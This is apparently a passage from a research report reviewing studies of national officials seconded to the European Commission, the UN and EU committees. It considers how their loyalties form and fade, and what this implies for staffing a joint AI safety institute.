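
Professional staff often said their nationality had faded. One spoke of having "removed myself as a citizen" of the home country, and another, who had two nationalities, presented the one that caused less trouble at work. Some distinguished the interests of their country's people from those of its government, so UN work that annoyed the government didn't have to seem disloyal to the nation. Mele and colleagues call this process "national identity dilution" and think regular moves between countries strengthen it.

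Secondees are less likely than permanent staff to lose their national perspective. Mele and colleagues contrast UN staff with diplomats, who keep that perspective because they regularly return to a post at home. A seconded expert who expects to be back at the ministry in two years is more like the diplomat than the UN professional.

Some of the low scores also have an organisational explanation. The two agencies try not to send international staff to their home countries, and staff under pressure can report it confidentially or withdraw from a mission. Some staff may report no conflicts because their employer has kept them away from the situations that cause them. A joint AI safety institute could similarly keep evaluators away from models built in their own country. That would work without changing anyone's loyalties, but it could leave the institute short of expertise if most of the people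 who understood a particular model came from the country that built it. The UN agencies lose local expertise in a similar way.

Mele and colleagues admit that a single question is a weak measure of something as complicated as loyalty. A low score could come from someone devoted to the UN, someone whose country has no stake in the agency's work, or someone who favours their home country without noticing a conflict. People who reported conflicts with their country's interests also tended to report conflicts with their own values, which suggests that some respondents were more likely than others to see or admit to conflicts of any kind.

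### Age at entry and borrowed experts

Most established experts on loan to an institute would resemble Hooghe's later recruits. Hooghe considers it close to impossible for an international organisation to change such people's views substantially.

During a four-year secondment, the Commission's normal maximum, support would rise by a negligible 0.06 points on the seven-point scale at the rate of 0.014 points a year. At the early joiners' rate of 0.077 points a year, it would rise by 0.3 points over four years and by 0.15 over two, which is as long as about half of the Dutch secondees stayed. These estimates assume that secondees' support rises at the same rate as that of permanent staff. They would probably be too high if permanent staff became more supportive because they depended on their employer.

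Joint institutes could recruit younger people, for example straight from doctoral programmes, and AI research may offer more of them than a ministry does. That should help if youth is what matters, but much less if what matters is spending a whole career in one place, because a 27-year-old on loan would still have a home employer deciding on the next job. Hooghe's data can't separate the two explanations, since the people who joined young also spent their whole careers in one place.

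In either case, people differ much more on arrival than four years of service seem likely to change them. Officials from the most and least federal countries were almost two points apart. An institute that wanted staff committed to joint work would probably gain more from choosing its secondees carefully, if home governments let it, than from extending their stay.

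## Surveys of national officials on secondment and in joint committees

Secondees rarely stay long enough for the slow changes that Hooghe looked for among permanent officials. Governments and host organisations also want to know whose interests secondees serve during their stay. A one-time survey can address this more directly than it can measure change, because it doesn't need to establish what secondees thought before they arrived. In the largest survey of secondees at the European Commission, respondents were more likely to say they leaned towards the Commission than towards their home country. Research on national officials who sit on joint EU committees is more divided.

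### Who answered the 2011 survey

Trondal, Murdoch and Geys ran an online survey of all 1,098 secondees from January to April 2011, with help from CLENAD, the secondees' own interest organisation. *Representative Bureaucracy and the Role of Expertise in Politics* (2015) reports 667 replies, a response rate of just over 60 per cent. Many people skipped questions, so the analyses use about 400 to 450 respondents, or roughly two in five of all secondees.

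These respondents worked in much the same mix of departments as secondees in general, so the researchers reasonably infer that a person's department did not affect whether they answered. Loyalty could still have affected who answered. A secondee who briefed a ministry at home every week could work in any department, and would have had little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it.

One in five respondents had a doctorate and 16 per cent had studied law. About 38 per cent came from countries that had joined the EU in 2004 or later, although those countries had only a fifth of the EU's population. Only 54 respondents worked in the two departments that the researchers classed as research, Eurostat (the statistical office) and the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's in-house science service). These 54 are probably the most similar to the staff of a joint AI safety institute, but they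 are too few to support firm conclusions about this group alone.

Respondents reported how far they acted as representatives of the Commission and of their government. They also reported how far they felt they acted as independent experts, on a six-point scale from "fully" to "not at all". They could claim all three roles at once.

The researchers measured independence from governments by subtracting each person's answer about their country from their answer about the Commission, so a positive score means a lean towards the Commission. A score of zero could come from someone strongly committed to both, or from someone who cares about neither and just likes the work. An institute would want to tell these people apart, since the first might fight for a compromise between governments and the second might not bother.

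### Secondees as Trojan horses

The fear that governments use secondment to influence the European Commission from inside is old. *Governing at the Frontier of the European Commission* (Trondal 2005) traces it to the political scientist David Coombes, who suspected in 1970 that secondees were highly conscious of their nationality and served as Trojan horses for their governments. A secondee could do this without spying, for example by drafting a rule to suit industry at home.

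*On Trojan Horses and Revolving Doors* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) used the 2011 survey to test when secondees might lose their independence, and concluded that in practice they are probably fairly independent of their governments. Respondents tended to lean towards the Commission, both in the role they felt they played and in whose interests they emphasised when making proposals. The paper describes this as attachment to the Commission, but neither question asked about feelings, so the answers are better evidence of how secondees see their role and what they say they do.

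A general lean towards the Commission also doesn't rule out a few secondees who put their government first. Suppose 95 per cent of secondees lean one point towards the Commission and the other 5 per cent lean three points towards their government. The average is still 0.8 in the Commission's favour, but 5 per cent of 1,098 secondees is about 55 people. In policy work, other officials will rewrite a slanted draft several times, but a single person could seriously harm an institute that held unreleased AI models or knew how to defeat their safeguards. Such an institute would need access controls even if its staff had excellent average scores for loyalty.

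In *Contracted government*, Murdoch and Trondal (2012) used the same survey to ask, more broadly, whether a government institution gets less loyal staff when it relies on temporary contracts. They found that secondees were largely integrated into the Commission and committed to the Commission as a whole and to their own departments and units. They attribute this to the secondees' primary affiliation, which they take to be the Commission, and to how the Commission organises its services.

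Murdoch and Trondal conclude that temporary staff are mainly loyal to the institution they formally serve while they are under contract. Their stronger claim, that the finding dispels fears of officials serving several masters, goes too far, because people can be committed to their unit and still do favours for a ministry. Loyalty during the contract is encouraging for an institute that wants its tests done properly. It is less helpful to anyone counting on former secondees to stay loyal to the institute, since it may not last after they leave. *Tensions of Governance in the European Commission* (2007), which draws on surveys of current and former secondees, found that secondment hardly creates lasting supranational loyalties.

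The survey also suggests why secondees might behave loyally without deep conviction. Geys and Murdoch (2012), who proposed the framework in which one person can both calculate and play a role, found that calculation and role-playing often shape secondees' accounts of their behaviour at the same time. Whether both were present depended on the secondees' education, how long they had been embedded in their earlier setting, and how new they were to the present one.

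Secondees could keep following the host's rules out of habit for some time even if the incentives changed, so it would be a mistake to sort them into opportunists and team players.

### Equal treatment, expected return and similar work

The Trojan horse study tested a mechanism called the revolving door. The idea is that secondees who expect to return to their home employer should be less independent than those who plan to go elsewhere, because their careers depend partly on keeping that employer happy. In *The Autonomy of National officials in the European Commission*, a summary of the study, Trondal, Murdoch and Geys report only weak support for this idea, though they still list secondees' plans for after the contract among the factors that help explain independence.

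This is one of the more surprising results, because the two groups have opposite incentives. Secondees who are going back may want to please their ministry, while those who hope for a permanent job in Brussels may want to please the Commission. If career incentives determined how secondees behaved, the gap between the groups should be large. But most secondees expect to go home, so the comparison group is fairly small, and some of those who expect to return may have a secure post whatever they do in Brussels.

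The weak result from 2011 also does not fit well with Hooghe's 1996 finding that career networks predicted senior officials' views on national influence better than length of service did. This may be because Hooghe's officials were competing for some of the best jobs in the Commission, whereas a secondee's return to a mid-level post may hardly depend on how one draft turned out. Governments may care much more about a secondee's report on a frontier AI model, in which case the 2011 result would be a poor guide.

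How the host organisation treated secondees mattered more. Secondees who felt that the Commission treated them like permanent staff were more likely than those who felt treated differently to adopt the roles and behaviour expected of Commission officials. Trondal and colleagues see this as support for the wider idea that secondees lose independence when there is no clear break between their two organisations. Being treated as a visitor from the ministry constantly reminds a secondee of their tie to it.

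The direction of causation is uncertain. Someone who already feels part of the unit may overlook how a secondee's status differs, and a head of unit may give more responsibility to the secondees who seem most committed. Secondees do not formally have the same rights as permanent officials, but Trondal observes that they take part in decisions almost as equals. Much of the variation in treatment therefore probably comes from individual units, where managers can change it.

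A joint AI safety institute could easily treat secondees and permanent staff equally in desks, meetings and credit for papers, but equal access to models would be harder. If the institute let permanent staff see a company's unreleased system but kept secondees out for fear of leaks, it might encourage the divided loyalty it was trying to guard against. It could reduce this problem by granting access according to task and vetting everyone who does the same task in the same way.

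The two organisations could also differ in their surroundings. Secondees at the Commission work far from their old office, among many nationalities, in English and French, and in a building hung with European flags. Trondal thinks this might encourage a supranational outlook. But most secondees also do work much like their old job, which should keep them acting as specialists. It is therefore hard to predict how an AI evaluator would act when running familiar tests among foreign colleagues.

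Everyone in the 2011 survey worked for the same institution, so it cannot show how an institution's structure, culture or share of temporary staff affects secondees. A project description from the Research Council of Norway identifies the same limitation in most research on secondees. The share of temporary staff seems especially important for a joint AI safety institute. Permanent officials dominate the Commission, and its secondees can copy the organisation's habits. If an institute borrowed nearly all its staff, newcomers might have only other newcomers to copy.

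### Countries that want to keep power at home

Secondees' independence also varied with their home country. *Representative bureaucracy and seconded national government officials in the European Commission* (Murdoch, Trondal and Geys, 2016) uses a distinction from research on whether civil servants reflect the public they serve. Representation is passive when staff resemble the population in sex, education or nationality, and active when they promote the interests of the people they resemble. Secondees did not resemble the EU's population, but those from countries that preferred national to European powers over regulation and policy were more likely to see themselves as their government's representative.

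At least three explanations are possible. People from such countries may have grown up with the view that international bodies are places to defend the nation. Their governments, which nominate candidates, may have picked people who held that view. Or the governments may keep in closer touch with their secondees and expect more from them. An institute could do little about upbringing, but it could influence nomination, for instance by asking each government for several candidates.

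Murdoch and colleagues are rightly cautious in calling the result a potential for active representation. A secondee who feels like a government's representative might do no more than explain its position when asked. The preference for national powers is also a characteristic of the country, and the EU had only 27 members at the time, so other differences between countries could explain part of the pattern.

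If the pattern holds for AI, the governments most reluctant to share control would send the experts most inclined to speak for their own governments. Secondment would then help cooperation least in the countries where it is most needed, which would make pooled development harder.

Trondal and colleagues found that secondees from federal states reported weaker attachment to both their country and the Commission. They tentatively suggest that these secondees feel more loyal to their region, but their data could not test this. Hooghe, by contrast, found that senior officials from federal countries were the most in favour of European government. Both results can be true, because someone can approve of a strong Commission without feeling like its representative.

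### Doctorates and the expert role

Secondees can also be independent of their government without leaning towards the Commission, if they think of themselves first as experts. The article on expertise gives detailed estimates of which secondees did so. It models the answers, given on a six-step scale, with an ordered logit, a regression for ranked answers with no fixed distance between them. The table converts the estimates into shares. Each figure is the share of secondees who would see themselves as independent experts to at least a certain degree if half of an otherwise similar comparison group did.

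| Secondees | Comparison group | Expected share | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a doctorate | No doctorate | 65% | Significant at the 5 per cent level |
| With an economics degree | Other degrees, such as natural science | 37% | Significant at the 5 per cent level |
| In their second year | First year | 43% | Not significant |
| In their third year | First year | 51% | Not significant |
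| In their fourth year | First year | 56% | Not significant |
| In their fifth year | First year | 63% | Significant only at the 10 per cent level |
| From the 15 older member states | Newer member states | 50% | Not significant |

A doctorate made the clearest difference. People who had one had about 1.9 times the odds of giving a stronger answer, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 1.1 to 3.1. Trondal and colleagues think long university training makes people more expert-minded. They also suggest that economists claim the role less often because their field has fewer undisputed laws than physics or engineering. The link with doctorates could also arise because people who want to work as independent experts are more likely to take one.

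The effect of time at the Commission is weaker than the article's conclusion suggests. Trondal and colleagues argue that socialization inside the organisation matters more than what people bring with them, citing the stronger expert role among longer-serving secondees. But only the fifth-year estimate is statistically significant even by a lenient standard, and the second-year estimate has the opposite sign. Secondees normally leave within four years, so those in their fifth had received an exceptional extension. The Commission may have kept the people who already behaved most like independent experts.

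The results also held when the researchers controlled for department. They conclude from this that the secondees' own characteristics, rather than their departments, drive the results. That seems to conflict with their claim that organisational affiliation is the main explanation, so education looks like the safer predictor.

A joint AI safety institute would presumably employ many more people with doctorates in technical fields than the Commission does, so it could expect its staff to identify more strongly with the expert role from the start. That would help with honest evaluation. The effect on pooled development is harder to predict, because someone committed to good testing could support a common project or oppose it because its safety case is weak.

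### National delegates in Council committees

Many more officials meet foreign colleagues in committees than on secondment. Working parties of national officials prepare the decisions of the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate. COREPER, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU and their deputies, sits above most of these working parties. Officials in these bodies are in frequent contact, but their governments send them to negotiate for their own countries.

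Two studies of these officials appeared in 2005, in the same journal issue as Hooghe's study of the Commission, and reached different conclusions. *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe*, by Beyers, used quantitative interviews with officials from 89 working parties. Neofunctionalism predicts that the most involved officials will take on the supranational role most strongly, either in place of their national role or alongside it. Beyers measured the two roles separately, so an official could score high on both, and then compared officials with different amounts of European and domestic experience.

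Extensive exposure to Europe did not make officials more supranational. Officials with low involvement tended to add a supranational role to their national one, while those with high involvement did not. Experience at home seemed to matter more than experience in Brussels. Beyers explains that officials belong to several social settings, and that earlier ones make new roles difficult and unattractive to adopt. People also look for something familiar in an unfamiliar setting, so they bring their old routines with them.

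Beyers's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contact either, because governments recruit full-time delegates quite differently from officials who attend occasionally. If they choose people with strong networks at home for the full-time work, those delegates may start out more nationally oriented than the part-timers and become somewhat less so, yet still look no more supranational. Beyers took account of domestic careers, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

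Lewis (2005), in *The Janus Face of Brussels*, studied COREPER through interviews and a detailed case study of the negotiations over a 1994 law that lets EU citizens vote and stand in local elections wherever in the Union they live. The law was controversial, but COREPER quietly reached agreement on it and passed it to the ministers for adoption.

Lewis found that COREPER's members had internalized unwritten rules. They avoid pushing for a vote even when a majority could win one, drop arguments that fail to convince the group, and feel a duty to find solutions. One ambassador told Lewis that the assumption of consensus "penetrates, in my mind, everything we do". This was not always welcome at home. Dietrich von Kyaw, Germany's ambassador from 1993 to 1999, joked that people there called him the permanent traitor instead of the permanent representative, two titles that sound alike in German.

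Diplomats may behave this way out of self-interest, because they negotiate with one another every week and will need favours in return. Lewis therefore looked for restraint that self-interest would not explain, such as a delegation giving up a demand although it could have used a veto. This is a sensible test, but it requires knowing why the delegation gave up the demand, and ambassadors may prefer to remember their concessions as principled. Lewis accepts that the evidence does not disprove the self-interest explanation.

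### Why the two studies disagree

Beyers and Lewis disagree partly because they measured different things. Beyers asked whether officials took on a supranational role, while Lewis asked whether they had internalized rules for reaching decisions together. An ambassador can believe in seeking consensus and still see the job as getting the best deal for their own country. Lewis found no transfer of allegiance. Members spoke of a dual loyalty, to their own state and to reaching agreement, and saw no sharp conflict between the two.

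The settings differ too. Lewis names two conditions for socialization in COREPER: a heavy and intense flow of business, and insulation from domestic politics. The amount of contact alone can't explain the different results, since Beyers's most involved officials had plenty of it and were no more supranational than the others. Insulation might explain them, because COREPER's members are senior, work in private and can settle a matter before ministers fight over it in public, while a specialist from a ministry may have to defend every concession to colleagues at home.

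Evidence from other countries also suggests that conditions at home matter. Trondal found that among Danish and Swedish officials in Council working parties, more intense participation went with partial re-socialization, in which officials added a supranational role to their existing one. This contradicts Beyers on the effect of intensity. Beyers and Trondal (2004) compared Belgian and Swedish officials and concluded that institutions at home do much to shape how officials see their role. For example, a delegate with vague instructions from a badly coordinated government has more freedom to look for a common European answer than one with a detailed brief. The effect of contact may therefore depend on how the official's own government operates.

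Older research gave no more support to the contact theory. According to Beyers, most studies from the 1970s found that involvement in European or international bodies changed attitudes very little or not at all, or that any change was too hard to measure.

Delegates and secondees differ most clearly in their formal duties. Governments tell delegates to represent their country, and delegates mostly say that they do, though some add a second loyalty. The Commission tells secondees to serve only the Commission, and they report leaning towards it. Both groups' answers follow their job descriptions fairly closely, as role playing predicts.

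A joint AI safety institute would have seconded experts in its laboratories and national delegates on a board where governments agree on budgets and on what to publish. Lewis's findings apply to the board, whose members might learn to reach agreement efficiently if they met often and in private. But if a well-known model failed a safety test, domestic politics would quickly start to influence them again.

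### How far to believe secondees about themselves

Secondees have good reasons to call themselves independent. Their contract requires independence, so anyone who reported in a survey that they put their own government first would be admitting to a breach. Someone placed in the Commission to serve a government secretly would have the strongest reason to deny it.

The doubt most weakens the finding of an overall lean towards the Commission, since pressure to give the proper answer would push nearly everyone's score in the same direction. Differences between groups are harder to explain this way. Secondees from countries that favour national powers were more willing to say that they represented their government, so at least some respondents did not give the approved answer.

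Even comparisons between groups can mislead if some groups feel freer to be frank. Secondees from countries where most people distrust the EU may find it less embarrassing to admit to a national role than those from countries where the EU is popular, who may hide it. The result on equal treatment has a similar weakness because the same person reported both the treatment and the loyalty, and a cheerful respondent might rate everything about the Commission highly.

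Secondees can also be biased without realising it. An official trained in one country's way of regulating banks may sincerely believe it is best practice and recommend it to the Commission. A survey question about whose interests the official emphasised would not detect this bias. Similarly, an AI safety evaluator who had spent years working with one country's tests might favour models that do well on them without meaning to help anyone.

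A technical institute can test for national bias more easily than the Commission can, because it can repeat its measurements. It could give the same model to evaluators from different countries, without telling them what the others had found, and see whether they rate models from their own country more leniently. Policy advice rarely allows such a comparison, since officials seldom draft the same proposal independently.

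## Comparing current secondees with those who have gone home

If a secondee still feels loyal to the Commission after going home, that loyalty is more likely to be a conviction than part of the job. Trondal and colleagues asked current and former Dutch secondees to the Commission about their loyalties. The former secondees were much less likely than the current ones to feel loyal to the Commission and much more likely to feel loyal to the Dutch administration. Loyalty to the EU as a whole was about equally common in both groups.

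### Three surveys and fifty interviews

The study combines three surveys with closely matched questions. The first went by post in 2004 to 125 secondees, nearly all from Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Iceland. Of the 72 who replied, 44 were Swedish and 20 Norwegian. The second went to all 62 Dutch secondees then at the Commission, and 46 replied.

The third survey covered former Dutch secondees, most of whom had served at the Commission between 2001 and 2005. Nobody had a complete list of them, so the researchers used snowballing, asking those they had found to help find others, and reached 51 out of 91. The article counts all 51 as respondents, but Suvarierol and van den Berg, who worked on both publications, report that 44 filled in the questionnaire. That fits the article's response rate of 86 per cent. The researchers also interviewed 22 Nordic secondees, 8 serving Dutch ones and 20 former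 Dutch ones.

Among secondees still in Brussels, 69 per cent of the Nordic group and 70 per cent of the Dutch described their loyalty to the Commission as fairly or very strong. But the Dutch had much closer ties to home. Of the Dutch, 51 per cent had at least weekly contact with a home ministry working in their own field, against 6 per cent of the Nordic group, and a third felt strong loyalty to their country's administration, against 9 per cent. This is weak evidence because the two groups differ in other ways, but it suggests that a joint AI safety institute would not have to cut secondees off from their ministries to win their loyalty.

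The interviews show how mixed secondees' conduct could be. One former Dutch secondee had to assess documents from their department at home and always read them critically, which colleagues there did not appreciate. Another claimed to have been an independent expert, but added that the head of unit at the Commission had used them to leak information to their Dutch organisation.

### Loyalties during and after secondment

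The questionnaire asked people how loyal they felt "in your current function" to each body on a list. The table gives the share of Dutch respondents who answered "fairly strong" or "very strong". The last column gives the range of differences compatible with the data, allowing for sampling error.

| Loyalty to | Serving secondees | Former secondees | Difference in points | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
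| The Commission as a whole | 70% | 42% | −28 | −48 to −8 |
| Their Commission department | 96% | 48% | −48 | −64 to −32 |
| The home state or administration | 33% | 72% | +39 | +20 to +58 |
| The national government | 13% | 45% | +32 | +14 to +50 |
| Their ministry (the old one for serving secondees, the present one for former) | 73% | 77% | +4 | −14 to +22 |
| The unit they work in now | 98% | 90% | −8 | −18 to +2 |
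| The EU system as a whole | 63% | 70% | +7 | −13 to +27 |
| Their profession | 71% | 81% | +10 | −8 to +28 |

Trondal and colleagues report only percentages, so the ranges here are calculated from the average number of answers, 46 from serving secondees and 41 from former ones. For loyalty to the Commission, the standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 46), or 6.8 points, for serving secondees and √(0.42 × 0.58 / 41), or 7.7 points, for former ones. The standard error of the difference is √(6.8² + 7.7²), or about 10 points, so the 95 per cent range extends about 20 points on either side of the observed 28-point difference.

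Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the lower loyalty to the Commission and its departments, or the higher loyalty to the home administration and government. The result for the Commission as a whole is the least certain of these. The questionnaire listed some fifteen bodies, and that many comparisons will tend to produce an occasional difference by chance. The differences for the Commission department and the home administration are too large for this to cast doubt on them.

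The differences in loyalty to the EU and to the profession could easily be due to chance. That does not prove these loyalties stayed the same, because samples this small can reliably detect only very large differences. Loyalty to the EU might be anywhere from 13 points lower to 27 points higher among former secondees than among current ones.

### Loyalty to the present workplace

The primary-affiliation account predicts this reversal if the host is primary during the secondment. Almost everyone in both groups felt loyal to the unit they were working in at the time, although the current secondees' units were in the Commission and most of the former secondees' units were in the Netherlands. If working in Brussels had given most secondees a deep attachment to the Commission, the former secondees should have kept more of it, since their secondments had ended only two years earlier on average.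 Trondal and colleagues conclude that lasting effects of socialization are largely absent.

Role playing predicts the same reversal, and so does self-interest, since most former secondees again depended on a Dutch employer. The comparison is therefore better evidence that loyalty to the Commission doesn't last than it is for any one explanation of why it fades. The wording of the question may also have exaggerated the reversal, because a former secondee who still cared about the Commission might reasonably answer that their "current function", in a Dutch ministry, called for loyalty to the ministry.

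Loyalty to the ministry fits the account less well, because it was nearly as common among current secondees (73 per cent) as among former ones (77 per cent). Current secondees were about as likely to feel loyal to their home ministry as to the Commission as a whole, so they seem to have added a loyalty in Brussels to the one they already had. Trondal and colleagues say that secondees' primary loyalty does not go to the ministry that pays them. This is true if one compares the ministry with the secondee's own Commission department, but not with the whole Commission.

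Some secondees may still have internalized a loyalty to the Commission. Two in five former secondees still felt strongly loyal to it, though very few of them can have been working there. Of the 43 whose later jobs are known, only three had gone to the Commission or another international organisation. Seven in ten former secondees felt loyal to the EU system. In interviews, many secondees said they had come to see policy problems from a European perspective and had grown more critical of their home organisation's positions.

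But the Dutch secondees may have been loyal to the EU before they went to Brussels. Trondal and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the political scientist Edward Page's observation that secondees generally have contacts with the Commission beforehand and often want to spend some years in Brussels. Nobody measured the Dutch secondees' loyalties before they went, and the study has no comparison group of Dutch officials who stayed at home. Seventy per cent might be normal for a Dutch civil servant who works on European matters. Trondal (2007) attributes part of the supranational outlook of secondees at the Commission to re-socialization there, but that part could still fade after they leave.

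For pooled AI development, a general commitment to joint work would be more useful than attachment to a particular institute, because a pooled project would probably be a new organisation. The Dutch figures suggest that former secondees often have such a commitment, but they do not show that secondment caused it.

### Problems with the comparison

The two Dutch groups consist of different people, who may have differed from the start. For instance, 12 per cent of the serving secondees had held one of the top two civil service ranks covered by the survey before leaving for Brussels, but none of the former secondees had. Dutch policy was also changing. The Dutch permanent representation had appointed someone to look after the careers of Dutch officials in Brussels, and serving secondees reported more contact with home than former secondees remembered having. If the former secondees had always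 felt less attached to the Commission, the comparison would wrongly suggest that their loyalty to it fell after they went home.

Snowball sampling could bias the result in either direction. People who had settled back into a Dutch ministry were probably easy to find, which would exaggerate the return to national loyalties, but so were people who had kept in touch with old colleagues from Brussels, and they may have been unusually attached to the Commission. The ranges in the table assume random samples, so they do not account for either bias.

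All of the former secondees came from the Netherlands. Trondal and colleagues defend their choice of countries by saying that their theory predicts little difference between nationalities, but this assumes a prediction they needed to test. Dutch and Scandinavian interviewees thought France made much more deliberate use of its secondees, and the 2011 survey found that secondees' roles varied with their home country. An official whose government stayed in close touch throughout the secondment might have less of a shift in loyalty to reverse after going home.

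### Contacts that fade after return

Even if loyalty to the host fades, returned secondees could help a later joint project if they knew whom to call, but many lose touch quickly. Among serving Dutch secondees, 67 per cent were in contact at least weekly with colleagues in other Commission departments. Only 22 per cent of former secondees had weekly contact with anyone at the Commission.

Suvarierol and van den Berg asked how often former secondees used the network they had built in Brussels. About 28 per cent used it once a month, 25 per cent once a year and 18 per cent never, which leaves roughly 30 per cent who used it more often. Current secondees had much higher hopes of using theirs. The former secondees said they had once had similar hopes, so the current ones will probably be disappointed too.

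Former secondees who lost touch with their contacts usually did so because their first job after returning did not require the network. In other cases the contacts had also left Brussels. Some people kept up friendships unrelated to their new work, and a few heard news from the Commission before their own bosses did. Those whose new job matched their work in Brussels found their contacts very valuable. Even those who had lost touch thought they could build a new network more quickly because they understood how the Commission worked.

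Governments could therefore do much to keep former institute staff useful for later requests by giving them related work at home. This may be easier for AI evaluators than for policy staff, because a returning evaluator could run similar tests at a national testing body. But technical knowledge would probably go out of date faster, so an evaluator who returned to general administration might not be much use after a few years.

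### Careers after secondment

Many home organisations showed little interest in their secondees even during the secondment, and "out of sight, out of mind" was a common complaint. One former Dutch secondee recalled that their boss had visited their department without stopping by to see them. Another said that their ministry had told its staff to avoid them in Brussels, for fear that they would pass on classified information.

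Coming back could be just as discouraging. One secondee expected to hear, "Are you still alive? We have to find something for you." By the time of the survey, 27 of 43 former Dutch secondees (63 per cent) worked for the organisation that had sent them. Others had moved elsewhere in the public or semi-public sector, to private employers or to international organisations, and two had retired. Government kept some of the people who left their old employer, but that employer no longer benefited from what they had learned.

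Former secondees had not advanced much in rank. Over an average of nearly four years, 57 per cent had stayed at the rank they held just before their secondment, 29 per cent had risen one rank and 11 per cent had risen two. Suvarierol and van den Berg conclude that secondment had harmed careers, but their data do not establish this because they had no figures for similar officials who had stayed at home. In addition, 49 per cent of the former secondees said secondment had brought them at least some career advancement.

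The Dutch agriculture ministry was better at keeping its people, with seven of its eight former secondees still working there. Interviewees said it had a more consistent secondment policy, and some of its returnees had been promoted to posts that suited their experience. Eight people are too few to prove that the policy worked, and the ministry was heavily involved in EU affairs, so it must have had more suitable jobs to offer. Still, its record suggests that poor reintegration is partly a management problem.

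### Evaluations in Norway, Denmark and Sweden

Other countries' figures on return are more encouraging. Norway's agency for public management, Difi, surveyed former Norwegian experts for *Noregs nasjonale ekspertar i Kommisjonen* (2012) and received 98 answers from 131 invitations. It found that the experts stayed in public administration and that their employers used their skills. But few people in the administration knew what they had learned or whom they had met, and Norway had no record of how many experts it had sent since 1992.

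Difi may have overestimated how many stayed, because it traced many former experts through the government's own staff directory and had to search elsewhere for those who had left the ministries. Norwegians also have less opportunity to stay in Brussels. Norway is outside the EU, so its citizens can work at the Commission only on secondment.

Danish citizens do have that option, but most Danish secondees seem to go home. In *Svar på Europaudvalgets spørgsmål nr. 208*, the finance minister (Wammen, 2021) told parliament that in 16 ministries most former secondees had returned to the central administration. The answer includes no numbers and no information about the work they did after returning.

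In spring 2025 the policy analyst Varg Folkman interviewed 21 current and former Norwegian experts. His *Hvor godt fungerer ordningen med nasjonale eksperter i Europakommisjonen?* reports that all of them said their loyalty belonged to the Commission. A few nevertheless saw promoting Norwegian interests as part of their role, and a few shared unpublished documents with Norwegian colleagues they trusted.

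Nearly all the current experts worried that their employers would not use their new skills. Among former experts, several found their return disappointing, but several others were satisfied. Some said their knowledge of the EU had become useful only after a while, so a survey soon after return could miss some of the benefit. Some of Folkman's interviewees had been seconded more than once, and Difi had already advised employers to encourage former experts to go again. Repeat secondments are probably the closest existing practice to a cadre that governments can call back for joint work, but none of these evaluations tested whether people who go again perform better or feel more committed.

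In *Evaluation of the Normative Impact of Swedish Senior Secondments*, Dellmuth, Levin and Svensson (2022) studied Swedish secondees to the UN as well as the EU for a government committee on aid. They surveyed 68 people with experience of secondment and examined six senior postings. They call the failure to use returning staff's expertise the "most evident current shortcoming". Employers also gave too little credit for secondment in hiring and promotion, which discouraged others from applying. At a joint AI safety institute, a similar lack of credit could quickly shrink the pool of volunteers, because the best evaluators would have other attractive offers.

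The Swedish evaluation also gives a reason to doubt that governments want secondees to shift their loyalties. Sweden officially uses these postings to spread its own development priorities, and 72 per cent of respondents fully agreed that it should. Dellmuth and colleagues found that the postings had this effect in four of the six cases, for example by increasing attention to gender or climate. They do not see this as a serious threat to the hosts' independence, partly because Sweden's priorities rest on goals that the UN has already adopted. Governments have no comparable agreement about how much risk from advanced AI is acceptable, so a joint institute could not assume that its members' priorities would be as harmless.

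### What home and host organisations gain

Home and host organisations may want different things from the same secondee. *Exploring the organizational value of international assignments* (Renshaw, Parry and Dickmann, 2024) studied this at an EU financial regulator with fewer than 300 employees. The regulator is more like a technical institute than the Commission is, because it is small and has to recruit from a limited pool of specialists. In 2017, the researchers interviewed 13 current and 8 former secondees from 14 home organisations.

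Interviewees described sixteen kinds of benefit, including technical expertise, better language skills and lower labour costs. The host received twelve, all during the secondment. Only one, access to the secondee's contacts, continued afterwards, and interviewees thought it might weaken over time. The regulator also struggled to retain what short-term staff knew. The home organisation received eleven benefits, eight of them after the secondee's return, so it stood to lose most if the secondee did not come back or if nobody used what they had learned.

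These are secondees' opinions, since Renshaw and colleagues did not interview managers on either side. All but one of the interviews took place at the regulator's offices, so most of the former secondees had probably stayed on there. Their views about the benefits of going home may therefore be based more on expectation than experience.

Secondees at the regulator also had more responsibility than the rules suggest. One was in charge of four projects and was sometimes the regulator's only representative. Folkman's interviewees likewise said that the formal limits on their work at the Commission were often not followed. They represented it externally, and some had made procurement decisions for it. Some secondees therefore go home with experience of leading joint work, which makes them better candidates for a cadre than the rules alone would suggest.

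The regulator regularly offered its secondees permanent contracts. If a joint AI safety institute did the same, those who stayed would keep their skills and contacts up to date, but a government with only a handful of capable evaluators might stop lending them. The organisations that lent staff to the regulator had kept doing so. Renshaw and colleagues suggest that influence over the regulator's decisions during the secondment may compensate them for losing the person afterwards. If governments lent evaluators to an AI institute to gain similar influence, the institute would need independent checks on the evaluators' test reports.

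## Studies that measure the same people twice

Trondal and colleagues could not tell whether any individual Dutch secondee had changed, because the current and former secondees they studied were different people. Asking the same people the same question some years apart avoids this problem. An official who arrived with strong pro-European views and kept them scores high both times, so selection alone produces no change. Researchers have done this with permanent officials at the European Commission and with university students on exchange. They mostly found small changes in attitude, and the causes are not always clear.

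### Finding the same officials in two anonymous surveys

When Murdoch and colleagues wrote *Do international institutions matter?*, they knew of no earlier study that had followed an international organisation's staff in this way. They used two surveys of the Commission's permanent administrators. The first, in autumn 2008, had 1,901 respondents (14 per cent of those eligible), and the second, in spring 2014, had 2,209 (21 per cent).

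Both surveys had to be anonymous, so nothing in the data linked one person's two questionnaires. The researchers looked for pairs of questionnaires that matched on age, sex, nationality, any second nationality, level and field of education, study abroad, department and year of joining the Commission. They found 165 full matches, and nobody had more than one.

The number is plausible. If a fifth of the 2008 respondents had answered again, there would be roughly 400 pairs, minus everyone who had since left or changed department. A few pairs may be two similar people who each answered once, but this would mostly add noise. When the researchers allowed one small discrepancy, such as a misremembered starting year, they gained up to 48 more people and got similar but less precise results.

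The study excluded officials who had changed department, because they might have moved for reasons connected with their views. On average, the officials it included had joined at 33 and had served about eleven years by the first survey, so it provides little evidence about the first months in a new organisation, which are a large part of a secondment.

The outcome was support for the Commission's role in Europe. The score is the average of answers to almost the same two statements that Hooghe used, but on a scale from 1 to 5. Higher scores mean more support.

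### Comparing reorganised and intact departments

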